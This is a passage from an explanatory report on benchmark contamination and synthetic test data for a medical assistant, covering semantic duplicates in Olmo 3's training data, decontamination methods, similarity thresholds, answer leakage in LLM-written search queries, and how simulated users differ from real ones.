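| Jaccard similarity, MinHash | Texts that are mostly copied | Rewordings, edited short queries | Missed |
| Embedding similarity | Many rewordings | Some translations; also flags related topics | Probably close, depending on the cut-off |
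| LLM judge on closest pairs | Most rewordings and translations | Pairs that never reach the judge | Probably caught |

### Searching Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues used embeddings and a judge to look for existing duplicates in Olmo 3's data. They embedded a 1% sample of the data from the first, largest stages of training and everything from the later stages. The text came to about 260 GB, and embedding it took two days on eight H100 processors.

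They compared this text with four tests: MBPP (short Python tasks), CodeForces (programming contest problems), MuSR (murder mysteries) and ZebraLogic (logic grid puzzles). For each MBPP and CodeForces item, they took the most similar 0.1% of items in each of five training datasets, and selected either the top 100 or a random 100. Gemini 3 Flash judged each pair of test and training items, and Gemini 3 Pro checked the pairs that Flash flagged.

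Under their broad definition, a training item is a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, even if it asks for more. For example, a training item that asks for all the elements two lists have in common counts as a duplicate of an MBPP item that asks whether they have any. The reverse would not count. By this rule, a training query about ibuprofen and blood pressure drugs in general would duplicate a test query about ibuprofen and lisinopril, but a training query about lisinopril might not duplicate a test query about blood pressure drugs in general. A hospital would probably want to flag both kinds of overlap.

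The researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand to validate the judge. It identified at least 96% of the pairs labelled exact or equivalent, but when the training item included the test task as a special case, it missed 30.4% of pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It wrongly counted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates as duplicates. The researchers also report kappas of 0.78 and 0.90, but these measure how consistently the judge labelled the same pairs over ten runs, not how well its labels matched human labels.

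The search found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP item and for 75.9% of CodeForces problems. Spiesberger and colleagues call these figures lower bounds because they searched only part of the data and the judge missed some duplicates. But false alarms raise the figures, and they become more likely as the number of candidates per problem grows. If the two-stage judge wrongly flagged just 1.4% of unrelated pairs, about 76% of problems with 100 candidates would have at least one false match.

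A safer figure for CodeForces is 28.4%, the share of problems whose closest match was a duplicate. False alarms matter less for MBPP, where about 40% of the sampled matches were duplicates. For the other two tests, the researchers found nothing resembling MuSR's mysteries in the data they searched, but they found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test in one of Olmo's training datasets. The Olmo team has since fixed the error. Word matching can find exact copies, but only if developers use it to compare every training dataset with every test they report.

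### What standard decontamination removed

The researchers then applied published decontamination methods to the semantic duplicates they had confirmed.

| Method | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| 50-character strings (GPT-4) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| 13-grams (GPT-3) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
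| MinHash at 0.8 plus 13-grams | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| All methods combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The combined row for MBPP also includes two methods designed for computer code, each of which removed about 0.2%.

These rates are low partly because the definition is broad. In 63.2% of the CodeForces pairs, the two problems had different statements but needed the same algorithm, so comparing their wording could not be expected to link them. Only 9.9% were paraphrases in the same language. Most duplicates among medical queries would probably be paraphrases, so Yang and colleagues' test is the closer comparison. In that test, the 10-gram check found no rewordings.

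### Training on one half and testing on the other

Finding a duplicate does not show that it raises a score, but Yang and colleagues had already shown that training on reworded test questions can raise scores substantially. They trained Llama 2 13B on rewordings of MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and its score rose from 54.8 to 85.9, about the level of GPT-4. However, they repeated the training data 16 times and tested the model on the original versions of the same questions.

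Spiesberger and colleagues also examined how a model performs on test items that have no duplicate in its training data. They split each test in half, trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, called the seen items, and then tested it on the original items from both halves. Language models wrote the semantic duplicates. For example, for MuSR, a model wrote a new story around the same underlying facts.

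| Training material | MuSR, seen | MuSR, unseen | MBPP, seen | MBPP, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicates | 87.9% | 87.3% | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| Semantic duplicates | 85.8% | 86.2% | 55.1% | 53.6% |
| Similar items that are not duplicates | – | 68.6% | – | 48.8% |

Before this training, the model scored 66.0% on MuSR and 46.4% on MBPP. On MuSR, both kinds of duplicate raised scores on both halves by about 20 points. On MBPP, exact duplicates improved scores mainly on the seen items, while semantic duplicates improved them on both halves. On ZebraLogic, however, none of the semantic duplicates helped much, and one version lowered scores by more than 8 points.

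On MuSR, Olmo seems to have learned how to solve this kind of mystery, not just the answers to particular ones. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked solutions used in training, so Olmo could also copy a stronger model's approach. Olmo's score on another set of detective stories did not improve, which suggests that the skill was narrow, but this is weak evidence because Olmo was close to guessing on those stories. Training on the MBPP duplicates raised the score on a second programming test from 55.3% to 67.0%.

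Training on items merely similar to the test questions gave no clear gain on MuSR or MBPP and lowered the ZebraLogic score from 36.9% to 22.9%. This suggests that training on the same topic as the test is not enough to inflate a score. The evidence from MuSR is weak, though, because the closest training items had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4 and were not murder mysteries of the same kind.

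Another experiment used a more realistic proportion of duplicates. The researchers estimated from the MBPP search that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item. They then replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with four semantic duplicates of each of 125 MuSR items. After ten passes through the data, they compared each model with a version trained on the clean set.

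| Model | Unseen items, clean training | Unseen items, training with duplicates | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 11.4 |

Olmo's gain is the least certain. There was no difference after five passes, and part of the later gap came from the clean model getting worse. The level of contamination is also realistic only for a heavily duplicated test such as MBPP, since the researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR.

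The clean training set had no added murder mysteries, so the gain combines the effect of duplicates with the effect of practice on this type of puzzle. Replacing the 500 duplicates with 500 new mysteries that match nothing in the test would separate the two effects, but the researchers did not test this.

### When one prompt writes both sets

If the hospital used one generator and one prompt to write all 11,000 queries, it could delete every training query that matched a test query. The test queries would then be like the unseen mysteries, with no match in the training data even though the same process produced both. Scores on the unseen mysteries still rose by 10 to 11 points, so the hospital's test might partly measure how familiar the assistant is with that prompt's output.

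This is an inference from experiments on code and reasoning puzzles, not medical queries. MuSR's mysteries follow a strict pattern in which the solver weighs two suspects' means, motive and opportunity. A prompt that varies the symptom, persona and level of disclosure would produce less uniform queries, so the effect might be smaller. However, ZebraLogic's puzzles are also uniform, and semantic duplicates of them gave almost no benefit.

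Generators repeat patterns that an overlap check would miss. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models from the Institute of Foundation Models, the K2 Team had GPT-OSS-120B write 259 million programming tasks. Even tasks about the same concept shared only about 1% of their 5-grams, but 73% ended with "Good luck!" The team removed the phrase. A medical generator's patterns could be harder to notice. If the assistant learned to rely on one, such as the word "crushing" in every heart patient's message, that would raise its score on a test generated from the same prompt.

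Splitting by topic, as the Czech team did, keeps similar scenarios apart but does not remove these habits. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a control test from the same field. The hospital could build one by having a different generator write 200 queries from a different prompt, or by asking its nurses to write them. If training raises the assistant's score from 80% to 92% on the original test but only from 80% to 84% on the new one, up to 8 of the 12 points might come from familiarity with the original prompt. Comparing gains instead of final scores helps because one test may be harder than the other.

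A common check is to remove the test items that overlap with the training data and recalculate the score, but a small change does not rule out this problem. On MuSR, the seen and unseen items improved equally, so removing the seen ones would have barely changed the score.

### Choosing a similarity threshold

Any method that scores similarity needs a cut-off, and no single value works everywhere. Yang and colleagues found that a cosine similarity cut-off of 0.8 suited abstract algebra but missed reworded sociology questions, while 0.4 would have flagged many unrelated algebra questions. The right value also depends on the embedding model. For the same programming test, they used 0.9 with one model and 0.6 with another.

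In the Olmo 3 search, less than 1% of pairs with a cosine similarity below about 0.35 were duplicates. The share rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7 and reached 60–85% above 0.8. A cut-off of 0.8 would therefore delete some non-duplicates and leave many duplicates in place. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest 0.5 to 0.6 as a practical range for their model.

A developer can choose a suitable threshold by having people label a sample. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026), which measures overlap between fact-checking articles, bases its 0.6 threshold on a human review of 180 claims. The hospital could pair each of its 1,000 test queries with the 20 closest training queries and have clinicians label 100 pairs from each similarity range. The results below are invented.

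| Cosine similarity | Pairs | Duplicates in sample of 100 | Estimated duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 400 | 75 | 300 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 2,600 | 20 | 520 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 17,000 | 2 | 340 |

A cut-off of 0.8 would find 300 of the estimated 1,160 duplicates (26%) and wrongly flag 100 pairs. A cut-off of 0.6 would find 820 (71%) but wrongly flag 2,180. If an LLM judge read all 20,000 pairs, recognised 90% of duplicates and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, it would find about 1,040 and wrongly flag about 940. The judge is clearly better here, but the estimate for the lowest range is rough, because finding 2 duplicates in 100 pairs is compatible with anything from about 90 to 1,200 duplicates in that range.

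*TRACER* (2026), a tool for checking programming data, saves some of this work with two thresholds. It treats pairs above the upper one as duplicates, ignores pairs below the lower one, and has an LLM judge only those in between. For medical queries, the hospital should probably have the LLM judge the top group too, because changing one number can reverse the right answer. "Is 200 mg of ibuprofen all right for my 12-kilo toddler?" and the same question about a 22-kilo child would have almost identical embeddings, but the dose is too high for the first child and normal for the second.

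### What deleting too much costs

A strict overlap filter can remove the training items that a specialised system most needs. *MiST* (2026), a project on cybersecurity models, drops any training item that shares even one 13-gram with a test question or answer. This removed about 3.78% of the candidate items. Most were synthetic items that the team had built from public catalogues of software flaws and attack methods, and they overlapped with test questions that mentioned the same identifiers. Some of these items may have covered quite different material from the test questions.

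Medicine has the same problem because it has a limited number of common dangers. If the hospital deleted every training query about ibuprofen and blood pressure drugs, the assistant would look less contaminated but might give worse advice. *IronLLM* (2026), which describes small models for robots and similar devices, uses a more careful rule. An LLM judge and then a person check every pair with a cosine similarity above 0.8. A pair counts as contamination only if the two items have the same meaning and test the same thing. Related items built independently do not count.

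The hospital can therefore keep a common drug combination in both the training and test sets if the patients are different, and it could do the same with head injuries in people on blood thinners. The exception is when the test is meant to measure how the assistant handles unfamiliar dangers.

Removing the test item instead keeps the training data intact. *MedPsy* (2026), a paper on small medical models, used only the official training portions of public datasets, but MedQA training questions still appeared in the MedXpertQA test and MedMCQA training questions in the AfriMedQA test. The paper excluded the overlapping test items and scored the same models again. This can be done after training, but if common scenarios are the most likely to overlap, the remaining test will contain too many unusual ones.

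### What developers check now

Decontamination still usually relies on comparing wording. Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed the published procedures for nine major models, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5, and found that every method the developers named compared wording. Only Gemini 2.5's developers mentioned a check on meaning, and they did not describe it.

Some newer projects go further. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes looking for overlap with exact matching and 8-grams, then with embeddings and an LLM. Rufus-Air's developers manually checked the closest matches to their mathematics and knowledge tests, but warn that such filters cannot rule out all leakage.

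The K2 Team's procedure, from November 2026, is a careful version of word matching. It looks for runs of eight tokens (words or parts of words) that a training document shares with a test item, and extends each match as far as possible. Rare runs count more than common ones, and short test items must match more closely than long ones. If the score is at least 0.85, the team deletes the whole training document.

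By the time of the report, the filter had removed 88,625 documents, and no dataset had matches in more than 0.026% of its documents. But most of the matches were nearly exact copies, and *K2-Horizon* states that the method will not find paraphrased or translated items. This is a considerable gap because about 10 trillion tokens of the training data are synthetic, including mathematics problems that a model rewrote as study guides and dialogues. If a test problem were among them, the new wording could hide it from the filter.

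A hospital that builds on someone else's model usually cannot search that model's training data. It can give the model the beginning of a test question and see whether the model completes it, but Yang and colleagues point out that a model trained on a reworded version would not complete the original. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) checks the output of four models for items from 20 tests, and cautions that finding no match does not prove the training data is free of test items.

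MedGuard's developers face this problem with their medical guardrail test. They kept different versions of the same case together and excluded the test records from their prescription training data. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* lists a full overlap audit as unavailable, and such an audit would require the training data of every model they compared, including closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. But they could search their own data for semantic duplicates. The prescription questions would be a good place to start, because a training case about a different patient could still include the same two drugs as a test case.

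## Queries that contain the answer: the UQV100 search experiment

A test query can contain its own answer even if nothing in the training data resembles the query. Suppose a friend visited Britain during the outbreak of mad cow disease and now worries about his health. Someone trying to help might search for "mad cow disease symptoms in humans". A language model given this story wrote the query "NHS guidance prion disease symptoms classic vs variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob". Prions are the misfolded proteins that cause the disease, and variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob is its human form. Most people would learn these terms only from the search results.

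The example comes from *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (Ma, Wanyan and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 77,004 queries that eight models wrote for 100 such stories. Answer-side concepts, which come from the documents a user is trying to find, made up 7.40% of the non-generic concepts in these queries. They appeared in queries for 97 of the 100 stories, and no prompt eliminated them. But people who checked a sample of the flagged concepts confirmed at most 68.2%, and the concepts explained less than 2% of the variance in overall search results.

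### What people typed

The human queries come from UQV100, a collection that Bailey, Moffat and colleagues published in 2016. They wrote 100 short background stories and asked crowd workers for the first query they would type in each situation. The workers saw no search results, only the story. One story describes a dream of going fishing in Maryland, mentions that this may require a licence, and ends "How do you get one?" The question deliberately uses a pronoun because a fuller question would have given the workers a query to copy.

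After removing careless workers, Bailey and colleagues had 10,835 queries from 263 people, or about 108 per story. They then corrected the spelling and merged identical queries, which left an average of 58 different queries per story. For the Maryland story, 14 people typed "maryland fishing license", but 40 of the 53 different queries occurred only once.

Models do not reproduce most of this variety. Alaofi, Gallagher and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generative LLMs Create Query Variants for Test Collections?*, gave the same stories to GPT-3.5. It reproduced at most 18.7% of the human queries, even when the comparison ignored word forms and word order. They also warned that no set of human queries is exhaustive, so a person might still write a query that is missing from UQV100.

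### Tracing each concept to its source

Ma and colleagues used software to split each query into concepts (single words, names or short phrases). The software then assigned each concept to the first source in this table that fit.

| Source | Rule |
|---|---|
| Story | The concept, or a close paraphrase, appears in the story |
| Common human use | At least 10% of the workers used it for this story |
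| Rare human use | At least one worker used it, but fewer than 10% |
| Generic | It is a very common word, such as "guidance" |
| Answer documents | No worker used it, and it is prominent in the relevant documents |
| Unassigned | None of the above |

The category for rare human use includes wording that is unusual but genuine. For instance, fewer than 2% of the workers used the word "affect" for the mad cow story, but it still counts as human. A concept is prominent if it appears in at least two relevant documents and is among the 200 terms that best distinguish those documents from others.

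The intrusion rate of a query is then:

intrusion rate = answer-side concepts / all concepts except generic ones

In the model's mad cow query, "symptoms" comes from the story, while "prion disease" and "variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob" come from the answer documents. Ma and colleagues class "guidance" as generic, and "classic" and "vs" appear to be generic too under their rules. If "NHS" is unassigned, it still counts in the denominator, so two of the four counted terms come from the answer documents, a rate of 50%.

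Every human query in the collection, including "mad cow disease symptoms in humans", has a rate of zero because a concept that any worker used cannot count as answer-side. The 7.40% is therefore not evidence that models use answer-side concepts more than people do. A fairer comparison would treat one worker's query as if a model had written it and trace its concepts using only the other workers' queries. UQV100 has enough queries per story for this.

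### Five prompts and eight models

The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Three prompts gave the models only the story, and the other two deliberately included material from the relevant documents.

| What the model received | Intrusion rate | Queries with an answer-side concept |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 6.84% | 33.5% |
| Story, with an instruction to write as an expert | 5.60% | 41.5% |
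| Story, with an instruction to avoid unsupported concepts | 6.28% | 20.7% |
| Story and excerpts from relevant documents | 8.02% | – |
| Story and ten key terms from relevant documents | 10.16% | – |

The overall figure of 7.40% includes the last two prompts. For a model that has seen only the story, the average is about 6.2%.

Among the three story-only prompts, the expert prompt has the lowest rate of answer-side concepts but the most queries containing one, because its queries are longer. If the mad cow query had four more concepts from the story, its rate would fall from 50% to 25%, but it would still contain the same answer-side concepts. The share of queries affected is therefore a more useful measure for a developer. By that measure, the instruction to avoid unsupported concepts helped considerably, but one query in five still contained an answer-side concept.

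The topic accounted for about 67% of the variation in average intrusion rates, while the model and the prompt each accounted for less than 1%. Rates ranged from zero for some topics to 17.2% for the worst. Switching to another generator is therefore unlikely to solve the problem, and developers would do better to find the topics whose generated queries tend to include technical terms.

Selecting queries after generation worked much better than prompting. For each topic, Ma and colleagues took the 455 to 770 queries generated by the three story-only prompts and selected for the fewest answer-side concepts. This eliminated detected concepts in 99 of the 100 topics and cut their average rate from 6.23% to 0.06%. Selecting from just five candidates per topic eliminated them in 95 topics.

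The selected queries were somewhat worse at finding relevant documents. Their average search score was 0.157 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.176 for randomly chosen queries. Requiring each selected query to have at least a typical share of common human concepts raised the score to 0.174. The success rate covers only concepts that the software can detect, because the same rules were used to select the queries and measure the result.

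### How many flagged concepts a user could not have known

Three people read only the story and the query for 220 of the flagged concepts, and judged where a typical user would have got each concept. The published percentages imply these counts.

| Judgment | Concepts |
|---|---|
| The user would need to do research | 100 (45.5%) |
| The user might know it from personal experience | 50 (22.7%) |
| It is common knowledge | 49 (22.3%) |
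| It was in the story after all | 21 (9.5%) |

The precision of 68.2% combines the first two rows. This is generous, because someone whose uncle died of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease does not need search results to know its name. The stricter figure of 45.5% is below the 50% minimum that Ma and colleagues set in advance. Applying the two figures to the story-only average suggests that between 3% and 4% of concepts were genuine intrusions, instead of 6%.

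Ma and colleagues argue that many of the other concepts are still suspicious, since people may know a term without thinking to type it in a first search. This is plausible, but concepts may also be missing from the human queries because the sample was small. If one user in 100 would type a certain word, there is about a one in three chance that none of 108 workers will. With more workers, some of the flagged concepts would appear in a few human queries.

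Language models were poor substitutes for the human checkers. Six models classified as common knowledge between 16% and 32% of the concepts that people said required research. Their classifications often matched, so a panel of LLM judges would probably not correct the error. Physicians may also mistake medical terms for common knowledge, so the invented hospital would be wise to include lay readers in this check.

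### Small effects on the overall results

The other qualification is that the intrusion rate barely predicted search scores. The choice of prompt explained 0.9% of their variance, and adding the intrusion rate raised this to 2.1%.

Human and synthetic queries did score differently, but mainly for other reasons. The models' wording retrieved different documents, many of which nobody had judged for relevance. Of the top ten results, 91% had relevance judgments for human queries, compared with 47% to 74% for queries from the story-only prompts. The main search score counts unjudged documents as irrelevant, which puts the synthetic queries at a disadvantage. On a measure designed to tolerate missing judgments, the synthetic queries scored higher than the human ones.

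Answer-side concepts did affect the scores of individual queries that contained them. When Ma and colleagues deleted the concept from queries that had one, the average score fell from 0.165 to 0.117. For queries with two or more, it fell from 0.208 to 0.116. Deleting the same number of other words lowered scores less. But adding an answer-side concept to a query that had none also lowered its score slightly.

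The intrusion rate explains only a small share of the variance in scores, so it is a poor guide to how well a given query will do, but answer-side concepts could still make a test somewhat easier overall. About a third of the story-only queries contained such a concept, and deleting these concepts lowered those queries' scores by 0.066 points on average. That amounts to about 0.02 points across all story-only queries, whose average score was about 0.16. This is a rough upper estimate, because deleting any useful word lowers a score.

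### When the generator reads the answer first

The effect can be larger when a generator writes each question from the passage that answers it. *FormBench* (Venugopal, Olivetti and Welch, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4 to write questions this way from chemical patents. On 1,500 of these questions, simple keyword search came third among the systems tested. GPT-4o then reworded the questions until the weighted share of their vocabulary that also appeared in the answer passage fell from 69% to 26%. Keyword search lost 77% of its score and dropped to sixth place, while six neural search models lost between 43% and 52% of theirs. Nobody has checked whether the reworded questions kept their meaning, so some of the loss may come from missing information. But keyword search's extra loss is probably due to the removal of shared words.

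A model's vocabulary can also make a test too hard. In the Danish search system studied in *The Coverage Illusion*, synthetic queries used richer wording that matched the articles less well than real users' keywords did. Tests with the synthetic queries suggested that more than 90% of searches needed help from a language model, but only 27.8% of real searches did. A developer who trusted the synthetic queries would have paid for much unnecessary processing.

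In medicine, the generator is often given a guideline or a patient record. Given the invented hospital's head-injury rule, it might have the bus driver ask, "Could I have an intracranial haemorrhage because I'm anticoagulated?" The question names the danger that the assistant is supposed to recognise. BRIE's physician reviewers looked for a similar fault when they checked questions for findings from the current admission.

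Withholding a private record from the model should keep its facts out of the query, because the model has no other source for them, but this may not be enough for a public guideline, whose content the model has probably learned during training. In the UQV100 experiment, adding excerpts from the relevant documents raised the intrusion rate only from 6.84% to 8.02%, which suggests that most of the answer-side concepts came from the models' training.

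### Hiding the answer from the writer

Telling a model to act as if it did not know something is unreliable. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) told simulated survey respondents that they had never heard of certain real products, substances and organisations. When asked directly, the respondents never claimed to know them, but they still rated those with a good reputation 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale than invented items with similar names. The difference is small, and some of it may come from how the names sound, but it shows why asking a simulated patient what it knows is a weak check.

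The failure is much larger on reading tests. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) told six models to answer as a typical Norwegian pupil aged 10 or 11, who might get some questions wrong. Real pupils answered 69% of the questions correctly, and the models between 96% and 99%. Balog and Bakken got closer to the pupils' results by making the model first extract a limited number of facts from the text, then answer from those facts alone.

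The hospital can split its query generation in the same way. One model reads the guideline and lists what the bus driver would know: he hit his head yesterday, has a slight headache, takes blood thinners and wants to use ibuprofen. A second model writes the message from this list and the persona, without seeing the guideline or the word "emergency". The KMed team's generator similarly described each case as the patient had experienced it, without the diagnosis. The list must still include the blood thinners, because the assistant can't reach the right answer without that fact.

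Case reports can be divided by time instead. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) based 100 questions on published heart cases. They used only information from before treatment, so that the questions would not reveal what the doctors had done, and ran an automatic check for phrases that gave away the answer. An internist then reviewed the 100 questions, along with 60 factual ones, and corrected 40 of the 160. The paper gives no count of the corrections that concerned leaked answers.

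### Collecting a small human set

Even the second model may know the guideline from its training, so the hospital also needs to find out which words patients would use. It could write a plain story about each of its 20 most important dangers and ask 60 people per story what they would type. This gives a 95% chance of seeing any given word that at least 5% of users would choose. The stories should avoid medical terms, because any term in them would be treated as something the user already knew.

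The people who write the comparison queries should resemble the system's intended users, so a test of a system for clinicians needs queries from clinicians. A neurologist might well type "prion disease", and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that comparing against the general population overstates intrusion for experts.

Human queries also show which information people want. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compared synthetic questions with survey queries for a document-search system. The synthetic questions covered many documents, while people mostly needed a small group of pages on topics such as class schedules and exam deadlines. A system could do well on the synthetic questions and still fail to answer questions about those pages.

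### Filtering afterwards

The simplest filter removes the answer from the query. In *VeriDx* (2026), a model checks whether a patient's description directly states the final diagnosis, and if it does, the phrase is removed. This would catch "Creutzfeldt-Jakob" but might leave the related term "prion".

Clinical questions about a record need a broader rule. *Improving Information Extraction with Learned Queries* (2026) requires "Is the patient's hemoglobin 7.2 g/dL?" to be rewritten if that value is the answer. It allows a question about which blood abnormalities the doctors found, even though this points to the right area. Banning every shared medical word would exclude many ordinary questions.

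Other filters measure shared wording. The generator for *OBLIQ-IR* (2026) was told to avoid names and rare words from the source document, and a later check found leaked names at rates of only 1.7% to 6.4%. Queries for one of the four tasks still shared too much vocabulary with their sources. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) describes filtering queries for word overlap and then paraphrasing each one with a second model call. After these steps, keyword search ranked a correct passage first for only 36.3% of the queries.

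Paraphrasing a query removes the words it shares with the answer, but the query can still express the same knowledge. "Human illness caused by misfolded proteins" has no word in common with "variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob", yet a worried friend would be just as unlikely to type it. The hospital could instead generate five versions of each message and flag any term that appears in the guideline but not in the patient's list of facts or the human queries. It would then keep a version with no flagged terms and ask a lay reader to look for ideas that the word check missed.

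Some patients look up their symptoms before they write, so removing every technical term would make the test less realistic. The hospital could keep 100 of the flagged messages as a separate group and pair each with a plain-language version of the same case. If the assistant recognised 95% of the emergencies in the technical versions and 85% in the plain ones, the hospital would know that the patients' technical terms were helping the assistant recognise emergencies.

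## Simulated users compared with real ones

Technical terms are one sign that a language model wrote a query. Simulated users also tend to write longer messages than real ones, reveal more about themselves and praise the assistant more often. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) measured these habits with realsim, a method that gives simulated users the tasks from real conversations. They warn that simulated users may make an assistant look better than it is. In an Oxford study of medical advice, simulated patients did get better results than people using the same models, although it is unclear how much of the gap came from differences in their messages.

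### Replaying 1,000 real conversations

Liu and colleagues took about 1,000 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-1M, two public collections of chatbot logs. In each conversation, a user spent at least four turns on a single task. The tasks cover 16 subjects, and 215 of the conversations are about general health, mental health or nutrition.

GPT-4o-mini summarised each user's goal in fewer than 20 words, such as learning about the medical uses and effects of methylene blue. A simulator then pursued the same goal in a new conversation with an assistant. The researchers compared the real and simulated conversations on eight dimensions: what users asked for, the feedback they gave, their emotions, the personal information they disclosed, what they seemed to know, and the length, language and errors of their messages.

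They compared whole sets of conversations instead of judging each one separately, because a uniform style is hard to notice in a single conversation.

GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2 and Gemma 3 each played both a generic "human user" and a persona written for the task, such as "a newly diagnosed adult with type 2 diabetes". The seventh simulator, UserLM, is a model trained on real users' messages. The last two columns of the table give the distance between the simulated and real distributions, where 0 means they are identical.

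| User | Words per conversation | Words per message | Error rate | Distance in feedback | Distance in personal information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 150 | 21 | 9.17 | – | – |
| UserLM | 90 | 12 | 10.77 | 6.7 | 22.7 |
| Gemma 3, generic | 309 | 72 | 2.00 | 27.6 | 57.9 |
| Gemma 3, task persona | 412 | 79 | 1.98 | 25.4 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, generic | 418 | 60 | 2.06 | 45.4 | 49.6 |
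| GPT-4o-mini, task persona | 524 | 83 | 2.95 | 45.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.2, generic | 659 | 131 | 9.91 | 27.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.2, task persona | 2,102 | 300 | 6.52 | 27.3 | 91.5 |

The prompted simulators wrote 2 to 14 times as much as real users. Their instructions described people as lazy typists who make typos and split information across messages, but also said not to overdo these habits.

GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 had less than a third of the real users' error rate. GPT-5.2 came much closer. When simulating a generic user, it made errors at a slightly higher rate than real people but wrote more than four times as many words. Typos are evidently easy to imitate, so a developer who judged realism by spelling would rate GPT-5.2 far too highly.

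The simulators also praised the assistant much more often than real users did, and they often mentioned relationships, past events and plans. They had to invent these details because the task summaries left out personal information. Giving a simulator a task-specific persona made it write more and made its disclosures even less like those of real users, probably because models tend to work persona details into their messages. In the invented hospital example, the bus driver would be less believable if he announced that he was retired and hated to make a fuss. The hospital could reduce this problem by telling the generator which details he keeps to himself.

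Simulated users also asked for different kinds of help. Real people applying for jobs mostly asked the chatbot to write or edit something, while the users simulated by GPT-4o-mini asked how to improve a résumé. A test with these simulated users would measure how well an assistant advises more than how well it writes.

UserLM came closest to real users in its requests, feedback and personal information, but it had two advantages. Its training data came from WildChat, which also supplied some of the real conversations, so Liu and colleagues expected it to do well. They also followed its developers' advice to reject messages of fewer than 3 or more than 25 words, which ruled out long messages. UserLM's messages were, if anything, too terse, and their vocabulary was much less varied than that of real users. Training on real messages looks promising, but a fair test would use conversations from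 a source UserLM had never seen.

General health was one of the subjects in which simulated users' apparent knowledge matched real users' least well. One real user gave a full clinical case, including blood pressure, temperature and chest findings. UserLM was given only a 20-word summary saying that the user wanted a diagnosis for a patient's case, and it invented a 13-year-old having a panic attack. The mismatch is partly due to the short summary. A simulator with a full vignette, like Verily's, would have the necessary facts, although it might still disclose them too readily.

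Liu and colleagues did not score the assistant's answers, so their warning about optimistic results is an inference from how the users behaved. The inference is reasonable because an assistant that receives long, clear and friendly messages has less to work out.

### What happened when people used the models

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured outcomes directly. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday illness and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

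The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group whose members could use any source they would normally use at home. Each person read one or two scenarios as if they were the patient, then chose a level of care and named the conditions behind that choice. Each of the four groups supplied 600 responses.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models. In another experiment, they replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which played the patient in 300 conversations with the same models and then answered the same two questions.

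| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a model were no better than the control group at choosing a level of care, and worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

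The simulated patients did about as well as the models alone at choosing the level of care, so the simulation reproduced none of the difficulty that real people had. At identifying conditions, the simulated patients scored 34 points below the models alone, while real people scored at least 60 points below. The simulation therefore reproduced at most a little more than half of that drop.

The simulated patients were also too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong one. Running such a simulation ten times adds little to running it once, so a developer who treated the 300 conversations as 300 independent patients would be much too confident in the result.

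The simulation also did not reliably show which scenarios people would find hard. A scenario that scored 10 points higher with simulated patients scored only 2 to 3 points higher with people for the level of care, and no higher for conditions. These estimates are rough because each model had only ten scenarios, but simulated scores so weakly related to real ones are a poor basis for deciding which dangers need more work.

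The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those, the person added symptoms later. Two people described a severe headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which were signs of bleeding around the brain. The one who mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly received advice to seek emergency care, while GPT-4o told the other to lie down in a dark room.

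Information was lost again when people read the replies. The models' replies included a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers did. Verily's test could not have detected this loss because it scored the assistant's recommendation, not what a patient did with it.

The article does not report how often the models mentioned a relevant condition to simulated patients. That figure would help separate the effect of unrealistic messages from the effect of unrealistic decisions. A rate of 90%, for instance, would mean that the simulated patients' messages were much easier to interpret than real people's, while a rate of about 70% would mean that the simulated patients were mainly better at using the advice.

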